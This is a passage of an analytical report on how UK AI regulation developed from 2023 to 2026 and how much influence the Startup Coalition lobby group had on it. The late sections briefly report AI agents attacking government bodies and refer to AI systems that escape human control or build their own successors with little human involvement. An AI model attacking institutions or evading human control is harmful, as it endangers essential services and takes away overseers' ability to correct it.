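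The public also seems to have wanted more regulation. Leslie cited a national survey by the Turing and Ada Lovelace institutes in which 62% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. We can't tell from this whether they would have preferred a new AI law or better enforcement of existing laws, the choice that divided the experts.

### How supporters replied

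Supporters of the white paper mostly accepted the criticism about regulators' skills and funding. The CBI saw "a real danger" that a poorly funded regulator would fall behind the technology, and wanted a shared pool of experts. Walker urged the government to start paying regulators to do the work. Carnegie UK noted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had permission to hire 300 people for online safety alone, on top of a staff of about 1,000, which gives some idea of how much the work might take.

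They disagreed with the critics mainly about legal powers. The CBI argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and UK Finance made a similar point about primary legislation. Sulabh Soral, chief AI officer at the consultancy Deloitte, told the parliamentary group that the UK could take a flexible approach because it already had strong regulators and the rule of law.

This is a good argument against putting detailed technical requirements in a statute. It is much less convincing against the statutory duty, which would only have made regulators consider five broad principles. It barely applies to the request for investigative powers, because a power to demand a developer's test results does not go out of date when the technology changes. At roundtables held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, some regulators said that they might need new powers, and that real transparency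 might require the government to make companies disclose information. Their view should count for more than the CBI's on this question, though regulators have an interest in acquiring powers.

Roger Taylor, an adviser to Accenture, liked the principles and opposed hasty legislation, but thought the plan would fail because companies would not know what was required of them. He expected careful companies to spend time trying to interpret the principles while less responsible ones ignored them. To address this uncertainty, the CBI wanted the government to require regulators to issue clear guidance. It did not explain how the government could impose this requirement on independent regulators without something like the statutory duty the CBI opposed.

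Supporters said less about public participation. The CBI wanted more contact with both business and civil society, but its main proposal was a "business engagement forum". The government had held roundtables on marginalised communities and public trust, and a minister had chaired one for citizens. These let some people comment on the white paper, but did not give them the say Connected by Data had asked for in how regulators would later apply it.

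## Did the response change UK policy?

The response probably didn't change UK policy much. The government kept the sector-led approach, gave regulators some money and eventually proposed more ambitious sandboxes, all of which the Startup Coalition wanted. But the government had chosen that approach before the group responded, and many other organisations were asking for the same things. The largest change after the consultation was the government's argument for binding rules on the makers of the most powerful models, which the group had not requested in its roadmap.

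### The February 2024 response

In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed that existing regulators would apply the five principles, still without a legal duty to do so. It acknowledged "broad support" for the duty among people who answered the question about it. Nearly a quarter of them warned that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and about a third wanted additional legal measures, such as wider powers to investigate AI. The department still expected to introduce the duty, but first wanted to review the AI plans it had asked regulators to publish by 30 April.

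This probably pleased the CBI, which opposed the duty. But the government had always intended to start without one, so it was mostly following its own timetable.

The department also announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools. It had asked 14 bodies for plans. Split equally, the money would have given each body about £700,000, enough to employ three or four specialists for two years.

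The AI and Digital Hub was a pilot service in which four regulators (the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom) would give companies joint advice. They would also publish anonymised cases so that other companies with the same problem could use the answers. The hub would not supervise product tests or give companies access to data, so it wasn't really a sandbox. It would have been only partly useful to the startup that sells hiring software. The startup could have asked the ICO about applicants' personal data, but the equality regulator was not part of the hub.

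The department's thinking had changed most on the most powerful foundation models, which it now called highly capable general-purpose AI. It had concluded that many regulators struggle to enforce existing law against the developers of these models, and that regulating AI by its use may not hold those developers fairly accountable. It was considering licences, permits before release and transparency rules, among other options, but set no date for legislation. It might decide which models to cover using both computing power and tests of what a model can do, although half of respondents thought computing power was a poor guide.

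Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI. Founders had told the Startup Coalition they feared a change roughly like this, but the department wanted to bind only a small number of developers.

### Requests and results

The roadmap of October 2023 is the best available guide to what the group wanted from the government at this stage. Its four requests on regulation compare with the government's actions as follows:

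| Request | What the government had done by February 2024 | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity for regulators | Announced £10 million for skills and tools | CBI, techUK, Carnegie UK and many respondents |
| AI guidance on copyright, competition and other subjects | Published guidance to help regulators apply the five principles | CBI, and nearly a quarter of those who answered a question about support for businesses |
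| Similar rules in like-minded countries | Agreed a declaration on AI risks at its November 2023 summit, and promised more work on compatible rules | Some respondents |
| A shared sandbox, quickly | Set up the AI and Digital Hub, an advice service | Respondents in general, who strongly supported a sandbox |

The money for regulators fairly closely matches the Startup Coalition's request, which came three months earlier. But the department attributed its decisions about the money to regulators, not the Coalition. Most respondents had wanted a shared pool of AI experts, but the department chose a fund because regulators had said they needed skills in their own fields.

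The Startup Coalition's submission could have influenced the hub, which ministers announced in September 2023, after the consultation had closed. The roadmap appeared too late to do so. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that respondents had stressed the compliance burden on smaller businesses and startups, which was the Startup Coalition's main argument, and that such concerns were central to the hub's design. However, the department credited respondents in general, along with independent research that supported the same decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others had also made the same argument about small firms.

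### Why influence is hard to trace

The government set out the sector-led design in its July 2022 policy paper, 11 months before the consultation closed. The Startup Coalition published its first report on AI rules in July 2022 too, so the report could not have inspired the design unless officials had seen a draft.

Nearly all respondents to the relevant question agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles. The department received 359 written submissions and would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without the Startup Coalition's.

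The Startup Coalition is not on the published list of respondents, but it may still have submitted a response. The list contains 207 names, which leaves 152 submissions unattributed, and it also omits techUK and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which both responded.

Donelan came closest to acknowledging the group in the foreword to the response. She wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported the UK's approach, "as did Britain's budding AI start-up scene". She may have meant the Startup Coalition, or founders she had met. Elsewhere, the department thanked organisations that had helped it run roundtables, including Innovate Finance and Open UK, and mentioned its work with techUK on methods for checking AI systems. Since the department was willing to name these industry bodies, the Startup Coalition's absence from these acknowledgements is weak evidence that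 it did not play a large role.

The response may still have had a less visible influence. Lobby groups often succeed by helping a government resist pressure to change course, and there was plenty of pressure in 2023 to regulate AI more strictly. Donelan's case for light rules depended on the claim that they would help innovative companies, so it would have been embarrassing if the main startup group had disagreed. The group's support was probably useful to her, though it's impossible to say how useful, and other business groups would have defended the plan anyway.

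### Labour's missing AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. This resembled what Donelan's department had been considering, and it would not have applied to most startups. The new government repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, the annual announcement of planned laws, but did not publish a bill. By mid-2025, ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation further.

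The companies that the original bill would have regulated had much more reason than startups to lobby against it. The government also had its own motives for delaying the bill, probably including its hopes for economic growth and its wish to stay close to the Trump administration. It would therefore be a mistake to credit startups with the delay.

In January 2025, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which technology investor Matt Clifford had written at ministers' request, and broadly accepted its 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted ministers to support more sandboxes and pay for regulators to improve their AI skills, much as the Startup Coalition had in 2023. He also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI innovation. But Clifford had spent more than a decade funding startups and could easily have reached these views without a lobby group's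 help.

### Sandboxes and growth

In October 2025 the government proposed the AI Growth Lab, where companies would test AI products under supervision while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. The proposal was much closer to what the group had been asking for than the white paper's first sandbox was.

In a January 2026 study of the 1,000 UK AI startups that had raised the most private capital, the Startup Coalition said that Growth Labs had to open "in 2026, not 2027 or even later". It also praised the FCA for a newer "supercharged" sandbox, which gives financial firms technical help and infrastructure for testing AI. Berchem summarises the study in *The Startup Coalition's new AI Index*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon.

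The 1,000 companies had raised £20.2 billion between them and employed more than 35,000 people in 2025, an average of about £20 million and 35 employees each. Regulatory complexity was one of seven problems the group identified, along with funding, talent and risk aversion. But a company that has raised £20 million can easily afford the £990 that the government estimated it would cost to follow the white paper. The study therefore provides little evidence about the smallest firms, for which the compliance-burden argument is most convincing.

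Most of the UK's strength is in applications, and the Startup Coalition acknowledged that companies building them depend on the models and computing power underneath. It wrote that the application layer "operates at the pleasure of the lower layers". According to Berchem, it wanted international collaboration and investment to protect the UK from disruption. Dependence on these lower layers is also a reason to want legal duties on model makers, but Berchem describes no such recommendation.

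The May 2026 King's Speech included a Regulating for Growth Bill. Hallas wrote in *The King's Speech*, a newsletter for founders, that the bill would create a framework for fast-tracking sandboxes and pilot schemes in fields such as AI and defence. He said the Startup Coalition had "pushed for this" and was very pleased.

The case for the group's influence is stronger here than in 2024. The group had asked for a shared sandbox in October 2023 and for faster progress in January 2026, and the government proposed the framework after both requests. But Hallas was describing his own organisation's success, and Clifford, ministers and respondents to the 2023 consultation had also supported sandboxes. The group probably added to the pressure on the government to act, though there is no good evidence that the bill would have been different without the group's involvement.

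Hallas also welcomed the same bill's plan to give many regulators a statutory duty to pursue growth and innovation alongside their main objectives. The government proposed this two years after the UK had put off a legal duty on regulators to consider fairness, transparency and redress in AI. One of the regulators affected is the Health and Safety Executive, which Carnegie UK had wanted to play a larger part in AI safety. A regulator can pursue growth as well as its main objectives, but they will sometimes conflict, for example when a test would delay a promising product. Hallas wrote that the group would take part in discussions about how to measure the new duty. The choice of measure could matter a lot, because a regulator will behave differently if ministers count only the products it approves than if they also count the harms it prevents.

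### The cyber security bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister later in 2026, and that autumn he faced growing demands for a law on the most advanced AI. Some of these demands followed reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in the US, Canada and Australia. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, at first refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

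Narayan argued that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owner, but that is not a ban on training.

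The argument also fits badly with the Startup Coalition's call for copyright rules that favour AI companies. If ministers agreed to those rules, they would lose one of their reasons for not having an AI bill.

The government soon began considering another way to regulate AI. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the UK could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He was looking at how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, could also deal with AI cyberattacks and with systems that escape human control. For example, companies might have to report near misses. Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a Cabinet Office press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

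The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, made under powers in an existing act, and would consult industry.

Smith (2026) gives a more alarming account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article on the website UnHerd. Smith argues that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little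 time to examine it.

These accounts are compatible, because a government can take broad powers for a narrow purpose. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is reasonable, especially as Parliament usually examines secondary legislation less closely than a bill. The other main objection is weaker. Smith blames regulation for delays in releasing AI models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Such delays would matter to startups that depend on foreign models. But the UK reached 7% without an AI law, so we can't infer from that figure how many more delays this clause would cause.

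The effect on startups depends largely on who counts as a developer. A small company might adapt a freely available model to predict faults in an electricity network. If the rules covered only the original model's maker, the startup could benefit from the extra testing. If they also treated the startup as a developer, it might have to meet requirements designed for much larger companies. The Startup Coalition's earlier positions could support either approach, since it dislikes compliance costs but recognises that its members depend on models they don't control. The consultation on secondary legislation would be an obvious place to ask for a narrow definition.

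The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### The position in December 2026

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before the UK passed further AI legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. It would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent testing, and steering AI towards beneficial uses. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner, but the government has no timetable for an AI bill.

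The Startup Coalition had also asked for international cooperation, but it wanted to make rules similar across countries. Burnham is mainly worried about advanced AI that helps build its own successors with less and less human involvement. He discussed the plan with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and intended to speak to OpenAI's. This makes sense for a plan about the most powerful models, and it also suggests startups are no longer very important to this part of the debate.

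They have more at stake in the argument about ordinary uses of AI, where the government's position has barely moved. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with obligations proportionate to risk and stronger independent oversight. The government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, as ministers had in 2023. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), evidently written before the reply, campaigners complained of a "continued failure" to protect human rights from AI and said the committee had provided a clear blueprint for doing so.

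A startup that sells hiring software in the UK still has no general AI law to follow, only existing laws in areas such as data protection, equality and consumer protection.
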